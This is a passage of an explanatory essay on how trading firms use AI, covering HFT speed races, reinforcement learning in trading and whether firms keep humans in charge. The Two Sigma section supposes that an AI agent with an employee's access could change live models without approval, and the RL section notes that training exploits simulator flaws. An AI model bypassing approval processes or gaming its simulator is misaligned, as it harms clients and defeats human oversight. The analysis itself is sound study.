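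At Hudson River Trading, AI mostly speeds up researchers. In June 2026, Dunning put the gain at 50%, "Not 2X productivity" (eFinancialCareers, *Delirious traders spending $1k a day on AI tokens*). Staff usually spent $100 or $200 a day on tokens, and some spent $1,000 during bursts of experimentation. By Amdahl's law, a 50% gain means the tools speed up at least a third of the work, but it doesn't show that they can do the rest.

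### What "AGI-complete" means for the dispute

In May 2026, Minsky gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a reason to expect people to keep an important role. The blogger songkwwwwwww reports in *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring* that Minsky called trading "AGI-complete". The phrase adapts the computer science term "NP-complete". A problem in the class NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. By analogy, a machine could master an AGI-complete problem only if it had general intelligence. Minsky argued that the value of an asset can depend on almost anything in the world, so predicting it fully means understanding the world. This is an argument by analogy, with no proof behind it.

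The claim has to apply to trading as a whole, because narrow programs already make money from parts of it. Minsky says that models do well in normal conditions and that human traders excel when markets change abruptly. Days of abrupt change are also the most profitable for market makers. People still arrange many trades by chat or phone, where someone has to judge whether the other side knows more.

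Jane Street's approach to this supposedly general problem offers some support for Drexler's view. Minsky contrasts AI companies that train one model to do everything with Jane Street, which builds specialised models for particular streams of financial data. Some are very simple and respond in under 100 nanoseconds, while others are large and can take hours. People judge when the models no longer fit the market. The firm gets general ability from the combination, without building a single agent that has all of it.

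But the remark also weakens trading as evidence for Drexler. If trading needs general intelligence, firms may have kept their programs bounded only because no program could do the whole job. Twenty years of bounded programs would then be weak evidence of what firms will choose once they can buy a capable agent. Gwern would expect firms to want such an agent most on the volatile days that Minsky describes, when human judgement earns the most and waiting for it costs the most.

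On those days, Drexler would expect a better AI to give traders faster warnings and better options while the traders still decide. Gwern would expect firms to let the AI change the models, and the amount of money behind them, by itself. Minsky's account favours Drexler for now, but Cho's point about complex models suggests that the traders' advantage may be shrinking for a reason unrelated to progress in general AI.

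Other traders also expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*). They have an interest in believing this, but the risk of rogue agents would matter to their employers too.

### How one employee changed 14 live models

Committees and code reviews protect a firm only if nobody can bypass them. Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, knew by March 2019 of weaknesses in some of its investment models but did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee changed the parameters of 14 live models without authorisation. The changes gained some of the firm's funds and client accounts over $400 million and lost others about $165 million. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2025), charged the firm with failing to address the weaknesses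 and with related failures of supervision. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

The models stayed bounded throughout, and a person made every change to them. On paper, people needed approval to change the strategy, but in practice anybody who could reach the settings could change it.

The usual limits would probably not have stopped this. Caps on order size catch orders that are far too big, but a model with slightly different parameters sends orders that look ordinary. A check on total profit would have raised no concern, because the gains exceeded the losses by at least $235 million. The harm fell on particular clients, and a firm would find it only by comparing what each model did with what the approved version would have done.

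Drexler's separation between a product and the process that develops it depends on such permissions. An AI agent that writes and tests trading code could do what the employee did if it had the same access. Firms have a practical reason to grant it, because copying approved changes across by hand is slow.

By October 2026, Two Sigma was keeping a register of its AI agents. According to Robinson, John Feminella, who works on the firm's software architecture, said the firm automatically records each agent's owner, purpose and available tools. Feminella, who was speaking in a personal capacity, also argued that an agent that installs live software needs stricter checks than one that summarises support requests. The register covers agents that staff create through approved internal frameworks, so it could miss agents built another way. The employee who changed the models also went around the approved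 process.

### Do firms describe themselves honestly?

Most of these accounts come from people who are also trying to hire. Robinson thinks the need to recruit AI specialists is a big reason secretive firms now talk in public, and Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* (2026) also links the firms' new AI laboratories to competition for staff. Jane Street invites readers to think of it as "a research lab with a trading desk attached to it" in *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning*, a web page full of links to job openings.

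Recruiting can lead firms to overstate or understate how much their models decide. AI researchers like to hear that models run everything, so Hudson River Trading has a reason to use the phrase "significant fraction" generously. Traders and engineers like to hear that their judgement matters. In a 2026 talk about writing software, Minsky said that AI should increase people's effectiveness and understanding rather than replace them (according to *Now more than ever*, Antithesis, 2026). He may well believe this, but a firm would also want applicants to hear it. Man Group also has clients to reassure.

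If firms exaggerate the human role, the evidence shifts towards Gwern's view. The biggest worry is that public accounts would miss the most important case, because a firm whose agent could find, test and install profitable strategies without approval would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

Statements that don't flatter the firm deserve more trust, such as Dunning's modest productivity figure and Cho's admission that complex models are harder to adjust. The SEC has no stake in recruitment, and its case against Two Sigma confirms that a person could still set the parameters of live models as late as 2023. The case can't confirm how firms have used research agents since then, and that is where the firms' interest in recruiting most weakens the evidence.

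### Is the firm itself the agent?

The other objection is that the firms' descriptions, although accurate, don't describe the relevant agent. On this view, the persistent goal-pursuing agent is the whole firm, people and software together, and its pursuit of profit outlasts any of its programs. Firms do choose their own means of pursuing profit. Jane Street began building a business dealing directly with clients around 2013, and Hudson River Trading moved beyond high-frequency trading to hold some positions for days.

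Asked where Man Group's advantage lies, Fernando answered that no single store of code contained it and that profits came from a "whole network" of data, expertise, broker relationships and systems. Someone who inspected each program separately would see only narrow tools and miss the combination that produces the profits.

By itself, though, the objection doesn't show that AI is turning into agents, because a bakery also pursues profit for decades and changes its methods. Drexler's model assumes that organisations will have broad goals and will buy narrow services to serve them. If people set the goals and make the strategic choices, a trading firm is a good example of that model.

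The objection is stronger as a point about change over time. If a firm replaced its staff with software one task at a time, each new program would have a narrow job and so would score as bounded on the five features. The firm would stay as persistent and goal-directed as before, while people did less and less of its work. If software took over the last human tasks too, the firm would be an AI agent, although nobody had decided to build one. This fits Gwern's argument better than a single trading program that slowly acquires broader goals.

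An observer should look less at the scores of individual programs than at what would happen if the people left. Going by the firms' own descriptions, if the whole staff of a firm like Man Group went away for a month, the approved strategies would keep trading until a limit stopped them, and then nobody would be there to restart them. Their profits would fade, and nobody would retire the ones that had stopped working. The research agents could keep proposing signals, but none of the new signals would reach the market.

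The need for the investment committee's approval is therefore one of the main things keeping Man Group's system from revising its own strategy. Software could attempt the committee's job, since other agents already evaluate the research before the committee sees it. Collier is cautious partly for legal reasons. Man Group is regulated and has a duty to its clients, and Collier never wants "The AI did it" to be its only explanation for a trade. A firm that trades only its owners' money has no clients, so it would have one less reason to keep such a committee.

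## Does speed or better prediction win in high-frequency trading?

When a market maker's offer goes out of date, the firm has a few millionths of a second to cancel it, and speed determines who profits. Over seconds or longer, a better forecast is worth more. Man Group's committee, for example, can spend a week on a signal that may earn money for a year. Trading firms now spend heavily on both speed and forecasting.

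### A race in numbers

Prices of related assets move together. Traders in Chicago buy and sell futures on the S&P 500, contracts whose value depends on the later level of an index of large US companies. Traders elsewhere buy and sell funds that hold the same companies' shares. When the futures price jumps, the funds are worth more too, but existing offers to sell them stay at the old price until the sellers cancel them. Trading against an out-of-date offer is latency arbitrage, which traders call "sniping".

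Suppose a market maker bids $10.00 for a fund and offers it at $10.02. The futures price jumps, and everybody watching can work out that the fund is now worth $10.07. The market maker tries to cancel its $10.02 offer while nine equally fast rivals send orders to buy at that price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the market maker has a one-in-ten chance of being first. Otherwise a rival buys at $10.02 and the market maker loses five cents a share, as in the earlier example of adverse selection.

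In this case, though, nobody knew more than the market maker. All ten firms saw the same price at the same moment, and the loss occurred because the exchange had to process their messages in some order.

Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, the slides of a talk on market design, works out who pays. Suppose that investors make *I* ordinary trades in an hour and that the price jumps *K* times, by *J* each time. If every trade is the same size, competition settles the half-spread *h* where

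*I* × *h* = *K* × (*J* − *h*).

The left side is what investors pay in spread, and the right side is what the races are worth. With 500 ordinary trades and 100 six-cent price jumps an hour, the half-spread is one cent. At 100 shares a trade, both sides equal $500 an hour.

The market maker wins one race in ten, so the races cost it $450 and it keeps $50. A firm that only snipes also wins a tenth of the races and earns $50, so the two businesses are equally profitable. If it costs $50 an hour to stay as fast as everyone else, all ten firms break even and an eleventh would lose money. In this simplified market, investors pay for all the speed through the spread, which competition would push to zero if there were no sniping.

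The equation does not include speed. If all ten firms became twice as fast, the price would jump as far and as often as before, and they would race for the same $500.

### What the races are worth

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) compares the S&P 500 future with a fund that tracks the same index, using records accurate to the millisecond. Over an hour the two prices move almost identically, but over a millisecond their correlation breaks down, which gives the fastest trader a chance to buy whichever is cheaper. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, six years of investment shortened the median opportunity from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit on each stayed constant, as the paper's model predicts.

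They valued this one trade at about $75 million a year. But their data could show only that an opportunity existed, because ordinary order book records leave out failed attempts to trade.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses data that identify the traders who lost races as well as those who won. Britain's financial regulator obtained all 2.2 billion messages that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest UK-listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015, including rejected orders and cancellations that came too late. The paper counts a race when at least two traders try to trade or cancel an order in the same share at the same price, at least one succeeds and at least one fails. The messages must also arrive so close together that the second trader could not have been responding to the first, which usually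 means within about 180 microseconds.

The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the biggest companies listed in London, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If the messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have come that close together. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

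The speed races in a share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of trading volume. Six firms won more than 80% of the races and also made most of the losing attempts. In about nine races out of ten, a firm traded against an outdated quote before anyone could cancel it.

The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost about £53 for every £1 million traded outside them, compared with a little over £300 for the spread, so ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. Applying the London ratio to share markets worldwide gives a cost of about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how long a race may last, but this extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange.

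It may also miss a newer kind of race. Deutsche Börse, the company that runs Germany's main exchanges, found that from 2020 traders were using short-wave radio to carry US price moves to its market in German share-index futures. *The Long & Short End of The Latency Spectrum* (2023), Deutsche Börse's slides for an open day, notes that these races are over before other traders are aware of them, so there are no late cancellations or failed orders. A method that relies on those traces to identify races would not count them.

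Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, asked which firms make money from speed. Using trading records from Sweden's financial regulator that identified the firms, they followed 16 high-frequency traders in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. They measured speed by how quickly each firm could send a new order after someone accepted one of its standing offers.

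A firm outside the five fastest earned an estimated 10,900 kronor a day in these shares, compared with about 26,300 for a firm among the five and about 51,000 for the fastest. Speed in microseconds made no clear difference to earnings once a firm's speed rank was taken into account. The fastest firms made more trades but did not earn more per krona traded.

Fast firms may perform better because they are better run, not because they are faster. To check, Baron and colleagues used two occasions when the Stockholm exchange began selling quicker connections. Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down, and those that moved up improved more on every measure of performance. The researchers treat this as suggestive because it covers only seven firms.

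The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10 over the five years, while revenue stayed just as concentrated. But about half of the 16 firms were far slower than the fastest, and the slowest took around half a second to respond. Some of these slower firms presumably made their money other than by being fast.

### What fits into a microsecond

The differences in speed have since narrowed. On Eurex, Deutsche Börse's exchange for futures and options, the network imposes a minimum response time of 2,787 nanoseconds, according to Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025). In the most active products, about ten firms respond in under 2,830 nanoseconds. They are within 43 nanoseconds of the limit, about the time light takes to travel 13 metres.

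A processor core running at four billion steps a second completes about 170 steps in 43 nanoseconds. A small neural network with a million parameters needs about a million multiplications. Specialised chips do many of these at once, but sending data to the chip and getting the answer back also takes time.

The fastest firms therefore do the slow computation before the price arrives. A slower program might work out that if the futures price rises by the equivalent of three cents, the firm should buy 100 shares of the fund at $10.02. Engineers put that rule into a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure for a single job. When the price arrives, the chip compares two numbers and sends a ready-made order. Global Trading's *The need for speed*, a 2025 trade-press article, reports that FPGAs have cut reaction times from microseconds to tens of nanoseconds,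 and that neural networks can be too slow for the most time-critical step.

Some firms begin responding to a message from the exchange before they know the price it contains. The message arrives bit by bit, and the price and quantity can come up to 100 nanoseconds after the start. In "speculative triggering", a firm starts sending an order when the first bit arrives and reads the rest of the message while the order is going out. If the message gives the firm no reason to trade, the firm's chip changes the address on the half-sent order so that the exchange's network discards it.

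Gwern's argument about delay concerned human overseers, but in these races it applies equally to clever software. If a chip can respond in ten nanoseconds and a good model needs a millisecond, removing the model makes the response 100,000 times faster. The resulting program is about as far from an agent as a trading program can get. This strongly supports Drexler's claim that pressure to do one job well eliminates everything else. Deutsche Börse's slides call this end of the market the "Faster not smarter" limit.

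This support applies only to the moment of action, though. A person or a system still has to choose the triggers and revise them when the market changes. That work happens outside the race, so a firm could give it to an agent without slowing its trades, but evidence from the races can't show whether a firm would want to.

### Why firms buy so much computing power

Winning a race is a fairly safe way to make money, since about 80% of the London races at least broke even. Forecasts succeed much less often. Aquilina and colleagues cite Virtu's chief executive as saying that about 51% or 52% of the firm's trades were profitable.

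When a firm's predictions are right only slightly more than half the time, a small improvement is worth a lot. Suppose each trade either gains or loses one cent a share. A firm that is right 51% of the time earns 0.02 cents a share on average, and one that is right 52% of the time earns 0.04. One more correct prediction per hundred trades therefore doubles the profit, before costs. In a speed race, by contrast, the size of the prize doesn't depend on how fast the winner is.

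That helps explain the data centre in Texas that Jane Street showed to Dwarkesh Patel. The firm refitted it with liquid cooling and connected the graphics processors with roughly 8,000 kilometres of fibre. Patel noticed that the new racks used the site's entire electricity supply but filled a small fraction of the space meant for chips. Jane Street says the infrastructure supports both research and trading.

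The processors in Texas are too far from the futures exchange's computers near Chicago to win speed races. The distance is at least 1,000 kilometres, so a signal takes more than three milliseconds to arrive even at the speed of light, and firms win races by a few microseconds. The processors can train models for use elsewhere, or run models whose forecasts stay useful for longer than the signal takes to arrive.

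The best model size depends on how quickly the forecast loses value. Suppose a small model responds almost instantly and earns 0.02 cents a share, while a large one would earn 0.04 cents if it were instant but takes a millisecond. If the forecast loses half its value every millisecond, the two earn about the same. If halving takes ten milliseconds, the large model earns nearly twice as much, and if it takes a tenth of a millisecond, the large model earns almost nothing.

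Engineers can move that boundary by making large models run faster. In *Designing for latency and research iteration*, Daniel B., who leads an engineering team in the Shanghai office of the Dutch-founded market maker Optiver, describes three successive systems at the firm. In the first, traders built their logic by connecting boxes in a visual diagram, which let them try ideas quickly, but the diagrams grew until the system was too slow to compete. Engineers replaced them with a special programming language that compiled into fast code, which made machine learning practical in live trading. But the compiler needed more and more work to keep up with the traders' ideas. The latest system uses fast native code all the way from incoming data to outgoing orders.

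Optiver wanted a system that would not slow down as the models and their inputs grew. Daniel B. writes that speed and ease of research improved together in early use, but gives no figures, citing the firm's disclosure policy. His account, published on a company blog that helps to recruit engineers, suggests that the conflict between speed and model size is partly an engineering problem that money can reduce.

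### Where the profits are now

The best public estimate of what speed alone earns, $5 billion a year, covers shares but not futures, currencies, options or bonds, and it rests on data more than a decade old. David Taylor, chief executive of the trading-technology supplier Exegy, told Global Trading that the top firms, which respond in about nine nanoseconds, are "few and stable". He sees the fiercest competition among somewhat slower firms that trade many assets at once. Stephane Tyc of McKay Brothers, which sells fast data links, said that "flexibility now rivals raw speed".

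Both sell products to these firms and have an interest in attracting new customers, so their remarks are weak evidence. Spending on processors is weak evidence too, because firms may be buying them either because better predictions pay well or because their rivals have bought them. In Budish's model, firms spend the whole prize on speed and make no profit, and the same could happen with forecasting.

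We don't know how much each firm earns from speed and how much from accurate prediction. Even Aquilina and colleagues, who had confidential data, did not measure this. They could see only one exchange, and they were reluctant to examine individual firms' strategies more closely than they needed to. Firms also have reason to hide which forecasts work, since rivals who copied them would reduce the profit.

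Speed and prediction are also hard to separate. A market maker with excellent forecasts still loses money if faster traders reach its outdated offers before it can cancel them, so many firms need a certain speed to profit from their predictions. Baron and colleagues found that the fastest firms were better both at trading on fresh news and at avoiding bad trades on their standing offers.

The most interesting decisions for the dispute about agents take between about a millisecond and a few seconds. That is long enough for a capable model to run but usually too short for a person to react and help. If competition rewards software that reasons without human help, the reward should show up in these decisions.

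### Proposals to end the race

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges use frequent batch auctions, collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matching them all at a single price. Suppose a rival is 20 microseconds faster than the market maker. The advantage matters only if the news arrives in the last 20 microseconds of the interval, when the rival's order can still get in but the market maker's cancellation can't. That would happen for about one price jump in 5,000. Even then, several snipers would compete for the same shares, pushing the price from $10.02 towards the true value of $10.07.

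A speed bump is a smaller change, in which the exchange delays some messages. Delaying every message equally would not change the order in which they arrive, so some proposals delay only the orders that would trade against a standing offer and let cancellations through immediately. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives its own computers time to update orders whose prices follow the market. According to Aquilina and colleagues, several other exchanges, including the London Metal Exchange, also proposed speed bumps, but by 2021 regulators had not broadly agreed on what to do.

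The 17% saving is calculated from the race data, assuming that nothing else about trading would change. Some traders also deny that there is a problem to fix. *Rationalizing Latency Competition in High-Frequency Trading*, by the trading firm Headlands Technologies, quotes regulators who concluded that high-frequency trading lowers the cost of trading. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic markets have been good for investors overall and object only to the race. They point out that most of the fall in costs seems to have come by the mid-2000s, before trading speeds reached microseconds.

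Eurex has tried narrower measures and published the results. In July 2020 it created the address where firms can send unwanted half-finished orders. The number of messages reaching its matching computers fell significantly, but the share that firms send to the discard address has risen since. Later, Eurex began marking trades of a single contract near the start of its messages so firms could ignore them sooner, and speculative responses to those trades also fell significantly. Both measures reduced the load on the exchange's computers, but the race continued, with about ten firms still within 43 nanoseconds of the limit in 2025.

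Firms also look for ways around such rules. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, complained that rivals were deliberately sending corrupted messages to gain about 3.2 nanoseconds, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Slashdot's *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding*. Eurex denied any breach of its rules. It has since changed how it limits network traffic, which insiders regard as a ban on the practice, according to Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*.

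Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would stop the wasteful race to be first. Firms would compete to quote the best price instead, so better forecasts would earn them more. In a tenth of a second, one processor core can complete 400 million steps, enough to run a fairly large model, but a person cannot react in time. A reform meant to slow trading down would therefore lead firms to use more capable models for each trading decision, still without human involvement.

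## Why do few firms trade with end-to-end reinforcement learning?

The models described so far mostly do one stage of the work, such as forecasting a price, and leave the orders to other software. A reinforcement learning (RL) system learns by trying actions, receiving a numerical score for the results, and gradually shifting towards the actions that scored well. In end-to-end RL, one trained system goes from raw market data to orders, with no hand-designed stages in between. End-to-end RL comes closer than any other trading method to the agents Gwern expects to win, which improve by choosing their own experiments.

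### Selling 100,000 shares

Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the method with the example of a trader who must sell 100,000 shares within an hour. They describe the problem in four parts:

- The state is what the system knows when it decides, such as the shares and time left, the current price, the spread and the depth of the order book.
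- The action is the number of shares to sell in the next short interval.
- The reward is the price received, minus a penalty for pushing the price down and another for the risk of holding unsold shares.
- The policy is the rule that gives an action for every state.

Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over the whole hour. Selling 50,000 shares in the first minute might earn a high reward in that minute but lower the price the firm gets for the other 50,000.

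Plain profit seems the obvious reward. JonLuca, in *Markets as the ultimate RL environment*, a blog post, argues that money spares designers the hard job of inventing one. Halperin and colleagues reply that plain profit ignores risk. Suppose one policy earns exactly $10 every day, while another gains $110 or loses $90 with equal probability. Both average $10. A reward that Ritter proposed in 2017 separates them:

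reward = profit − (κ/2) × (profit − average profit)²

With κ = 0.01, the steady policy scores 10 and the erratic one scores 10 − 0.005 × 100² = −40. A person chooses κ, just as a person chose γ in Avellaneda and Stoikov's market maker, so people would set the goal of even an end-to-end system.

The forecasting model in a staged design can learn directly from its errors, because each past forecast can be compared with the price that followed. An end-to-end RL system only gets a score for its actions, often many steps later. But it avoids a weakness of the staged design, in which the second stage trades on the first stage's forecasts as if they were correct, even when they are wrong. Halperin and colleagues describe an end-to-end system that takes 50 days of high, low and closing prices and outputs the fraction of a portfolio to hold in each share. If it loses money, nobody can check whether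 the forecast or the trading decision was at fault, because the system makes no separate forecast.

### How rare is it?

Matthew Taylor, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, said around 2020 that RL "is not used much in finance, at least publicly" (*The case for reinforcement learning in quant finance*, Risk.net). JonLuca writes that most practitioners at serious funds still consider RL too brittle for live use and prefer to train models on examples with known answers. Even software for RL research often keeps trading divided into stages. The toolkit in *FinRL-X* (2026), for example, has separate stages for selection, allocation, timing and risk, and lets users put a learned model or a hand-written rule in each.

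This evidence doesn't show how many firms use RL, because firms keep profitable methods to themselves. Halperin (2018) wrote in *What Are The Latest Works On Reinforcement Learning In The Financial Field?* that some people had reported success in live use, but did not name them. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, the economist Itay Goldstein (2026) notes that the available data make it hard to study AI trading directly and suggests simulating the algorithms instead.

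Published research doesn't fill the gap. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (Pippas, Turkay and Ludvig, 2024) surveys 167 publications, and *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) cites it as evidence that weak testing is widespread in the field. The 2026 paper also reports that one of its own rules, developed on 24 shares, did not carry over to 82 others.

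Trading firms keep their methods secret, so claims that few of them use end-to-end reinforcement learning rest on testimony and the lack of public examples. The better reason to believe these claims is that the method faces severe obstacles, which firms would encounter whether or not they disclosed their work.

### Sixteen years to be sure

Suppose a strategy earns an average yearly return μ, after subtracting the interest on cash, and its returns have a yearly volatility σ. After *n* years, the uncertainty in the measured average is σ/√*n*. The t-statistic divides the average by that uncertainty:

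*t* = (μ/σ) × √*n*

Researchers commonly treat a t-statistic of 2 as the point where luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A strategy whose yearly return equals its volatility, which most investors would consider excellent, needs four years of data to reach that point. A strategy with half that ratio of return to volatility needs sixteen. RL needs more data because it must distinguish between many policies that differ only slightly. If the difference between two policies' returns has a ratio of 0.1, confirming which is better takes 400 years of data.

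Short horizons make this much easier. The strategy in the last section that was right 51% of the time gained or lost one cent a share on each trade and earned 0.02 cents a share on average. Its t-statistic after *n* trades is about 0.02 × √*n*, which reaches 2 after 10,000 trades. At one trade a day that takes 40 years, and at 10,000 trades a day it takes one day. This assumes that the trades are independent. Trades in related shares at the same moment are not, so a real firm needs more than 10,000, but making them still takes far less than decades.

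Noise can make RL fail even when nothing else is wrong. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained a system to play a broker who takes clients' orders and trades to offset them. Earlier researchers had solved this game mathematically, so Wong and Campajola knew the best action at every moment. The reward was correct and the rules never changed. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL method that changes the policy only a little at a time.

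When the clients without inside knowledge sent no orders, one of the two kinds of neural network the researchers tested came close to the best action. When those clients sent random orders, both kinds were still inaccurate after four million training steps. Yet networks of the same design could learn to approximate the best action when the researchers showed it to them. The problem was at least partly that the critic, which estimates future reward, could not reliably rank similar actions. The researchers also started PPO from the mathematical solution, halved the cost of trading and let it adapt. It closed 2.22% of the gap to the new best policy. These networks were small and larger ones might do better, but a real market is also much harder than this game.

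### Learning from a recording

Go programs can learn by playing millions of games because a computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly. Nobody has an exact copy of a market, so researchers usually replay past data and calculate what the learner's orders would have earned.

In the order book described earlier, buyers want 300 shares at $10.00. If a learner sells them 300 shares and the recording still shows their orders a second later, it can sell them another 300, and so on, until it has sold 18,000 shares in a minute without moving the price. On a real exchange, the first sale would use up those orders, and other buyers would soon lower their bids. The problem is worse in RL than in an ordinary backtest because training searches for whatever scores well, including ways to exploit the simulator's mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) lists similar shortcuts,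 such as trading at a price that nobody could have obtained at the time.

A firm could add simulated traders that respond to the learner, but the learner would then be trained on its designers' guesses about how people respond. The firm can find out how people actually respond only by trading.

### Changing markets and costly experiments

The market also changes after training ends. A company that sells options, which give the buyer the right to trade a share later at a fixed price, usually holds some of the shares to offset its risk, and the Black–Scholes formula is a standard way to calculate how many. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) compares a trained system with the formula year by year. In one training run, the system earned a higher reward than the formula in seven of the nine years from 2015 to 2023. In 2022, its reward fell below the formula's by about half of its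 total gains in the other years, although its average profit was only slightly lower.

Changing markets can also reverse a comparison between methods. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 methods that forecast returns and buy the most promising cryptocurrencies, along with two RL systems that used the same 52 market indicators but traded a single currency chosen in advance. Twenty-three of the forecasting methods made money on data from 2025. The RL systems lost 10% and 39%, while Bitcoin fell 8%.

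The researchers then ran some of the methods on live prices with simulated money, from June to September 2026. Only two of the eight forecasting methods made a profit. The one RL system they kept, MacroHFT, gained 38%, the highest return in the test, while Bitcoin rose 30%. But MacroHFT's ratio of return to volatility was 2.32, which over 0.3 years gives a t-statistic of only about 1.3 by the formula above. Neither RL's defeat in 2025 nor its win in 2026 is much evidence of which approach is better.

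A firm could get fresher and more realistic data by letting the system learn while it trades, but bad decisions would then lose real money, as Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making*. Suppose a strategy earns 0.04 cents a share, and the system experiments in one trade out of twenty and loses an average of half a cent a share on those trades. The experiments would use up about two-thirds of the profit. They may still be worth it if what the system learns from them stays true for long enough.

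The alternative, offline RL, learns only from records of past trading, which contain only what the firm chose to do. A firm that never held a large position overnight can't tell from its records what would have happened if it had.

This weakens Gwern's argument that a system able to act will learn faster than one that can't. The proof assumes that the system has enough data to find out when acting is useless. Over microseconds or seconds, a trading firm may have that much data. Over months it has almost none, and each experiment costs money and yields very little information.

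### Explaining a decision to an auditor

A bank that trades for clients also has to explain its orders. Vaslav Glukhov, who led a quantitative research team at JPMorgan, said at a 2018 conference that the bank could not justify an order to clients or regulators by saying that the machine had learned to place it (Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM* (2018)).

The bank later acted on a similar concern. In 2019 it introduced a deep neural network for carrying out currency trades, which it said would replicate reinforcement learning. According to *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*, another Risk.net article, the bank has since phased out the model, citing its complexity and problems interpreting the data, and now uses simpler models that are easier to explain to clients.

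Some developers try to build explanations into the system. *Using AI to Develop Optimal Trade Execution Strategies* (Kitikov, Maxwell and Papka, 2026) describes a student project at the University of Exeter in which an RL system sells a large holding and gives a short reason each time it departs from an even schedule. In simulations it beat the even schedule about two-thirds of the time, saving an average of 0.2%, or about $10,000 on a $5 million order. These reasons help a reviewer, but a sentence about stable market conditions may not capture how a neural network weighed its inputs.

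### Where firms use it

RL has done best on small, repetitive parts of trading, and its longest record is in execution, the job of splitting a large order. Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns (2006) describe *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* as the first large-scale empirical application of RL to this problem. They used a year and a half of order book data for Amazon, Qualcomm and Nvidia, training on the first twelve months and testing on the last six. The system had to sell 5,000 or 10,000 shares within two or eight minutes. At each step it observed the time and shares left and could change its asking price for them. When time ran out, it sold any remaining shares at whatever price buyers would pay.

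Splitting the year into two-minute episodes gave the system about 45,000 attempts to learn from, which is why the problem suits RL. The system was trained on the assumption that its orders had no effect on the later order book. In testing, its trades did use up standing offers, but the other traders in the recorded data still could not react to it.

Using only the time and shares left, the system cut trading costs by 27% to 36% compared with leaving the order at the best single price. Adding information about the market brought the total saving to 50% or more. The comparison favors the system because the rival strategy could not change its price until time ran out, and any sensible rule for revising the price would have captured some of the gain. The learned policy was easy to understand, since it accepted worse prices as time ran short and more shares remained.

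*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the study used historical data, not a live deployment. Banks later deployed similar systems. JPMorgan launched LOXM in Europe in 2017 and reportedly extended it worldwide at the end of that year, according to FIA. Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017) adds that the bank restricted the platform's trading behaviour. "LOXM does very specific things, but it does them well," Glukhov said. It chose the size and price of an order and how long to leave it in the book.

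Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) introduced its trading system Aiden in North America in 2020. According to *About Aiden*, a web page from the bank's AI institute, RBC Borealis, the customer sets the order and the time window, and Aiden decides how many shares to trade at each step. Its first version tries to match the average price of all trading in the share, weighted by volume. In *RBC's Aiden VWAP*, a trade magazine article, RBC executive Hilton says the system has discretion "within guardrails" and learns from its performance during and after a trade.

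Aiden is the most interesting of these systems for the dispute over agents, because it apparently revises its own behaviour without programmers rewriting the code. RBC launched a second version in 2022 with more possible trading actions and over 300 data inputs, up from more than 200. Risk.net's *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* reports plans to extend the technology to currencies and interest rates. Gwern would expect this kind of growth. But each version still carries out an order that a customer has chosen, and RBC, whose descriptions of Aiden are partly advertising, doesn't say who approves what the system has learned.

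Hedging options is a similar problem, with a clear task and a fixed end date. In deep hedging, a neural network learns from many simulated price histories how much of the share to hold. Halperin, Kolm and Ritter trained a system on a simulated share without telling it the option's terms, the share's volatility or the Black–Scholes formula. Its holdings came to closely match the holdings the formula prescribes.

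Published studies report large gains from RL in market making, but mostly in simulation. Hoque and colleagues reviewed 167 articles and found the most consistent improvements in market making. They also concluded that careful implementation and knowledge of the market matter more than the choice of algorithm.

### Hudson River Trading's experiment

Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (September 2026) is an unusually detailed account of RL research inside a leading firm. In the project, which interns ran, a long-term forecast set a target position for each stock, such as owning 6,000 more shares by the end of the day. The RL system used a second, short-term forecast to decide when to trade. On any one day it could only buy a given stock or only sell it, depending on the target.

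The researchers wrote a simple rule by hand for comparison. If the short-term forecast favours trading now, the rule trades at a rate equal to the remaining shares divided by the remaining time. With 6,000 shares to buy and 60 minutes left, it buys 100 shares a minute. If the forecast is unfavourable, it waits. If the required rate rises above a limit that depends on the share's volatility, it trades everything that remains.

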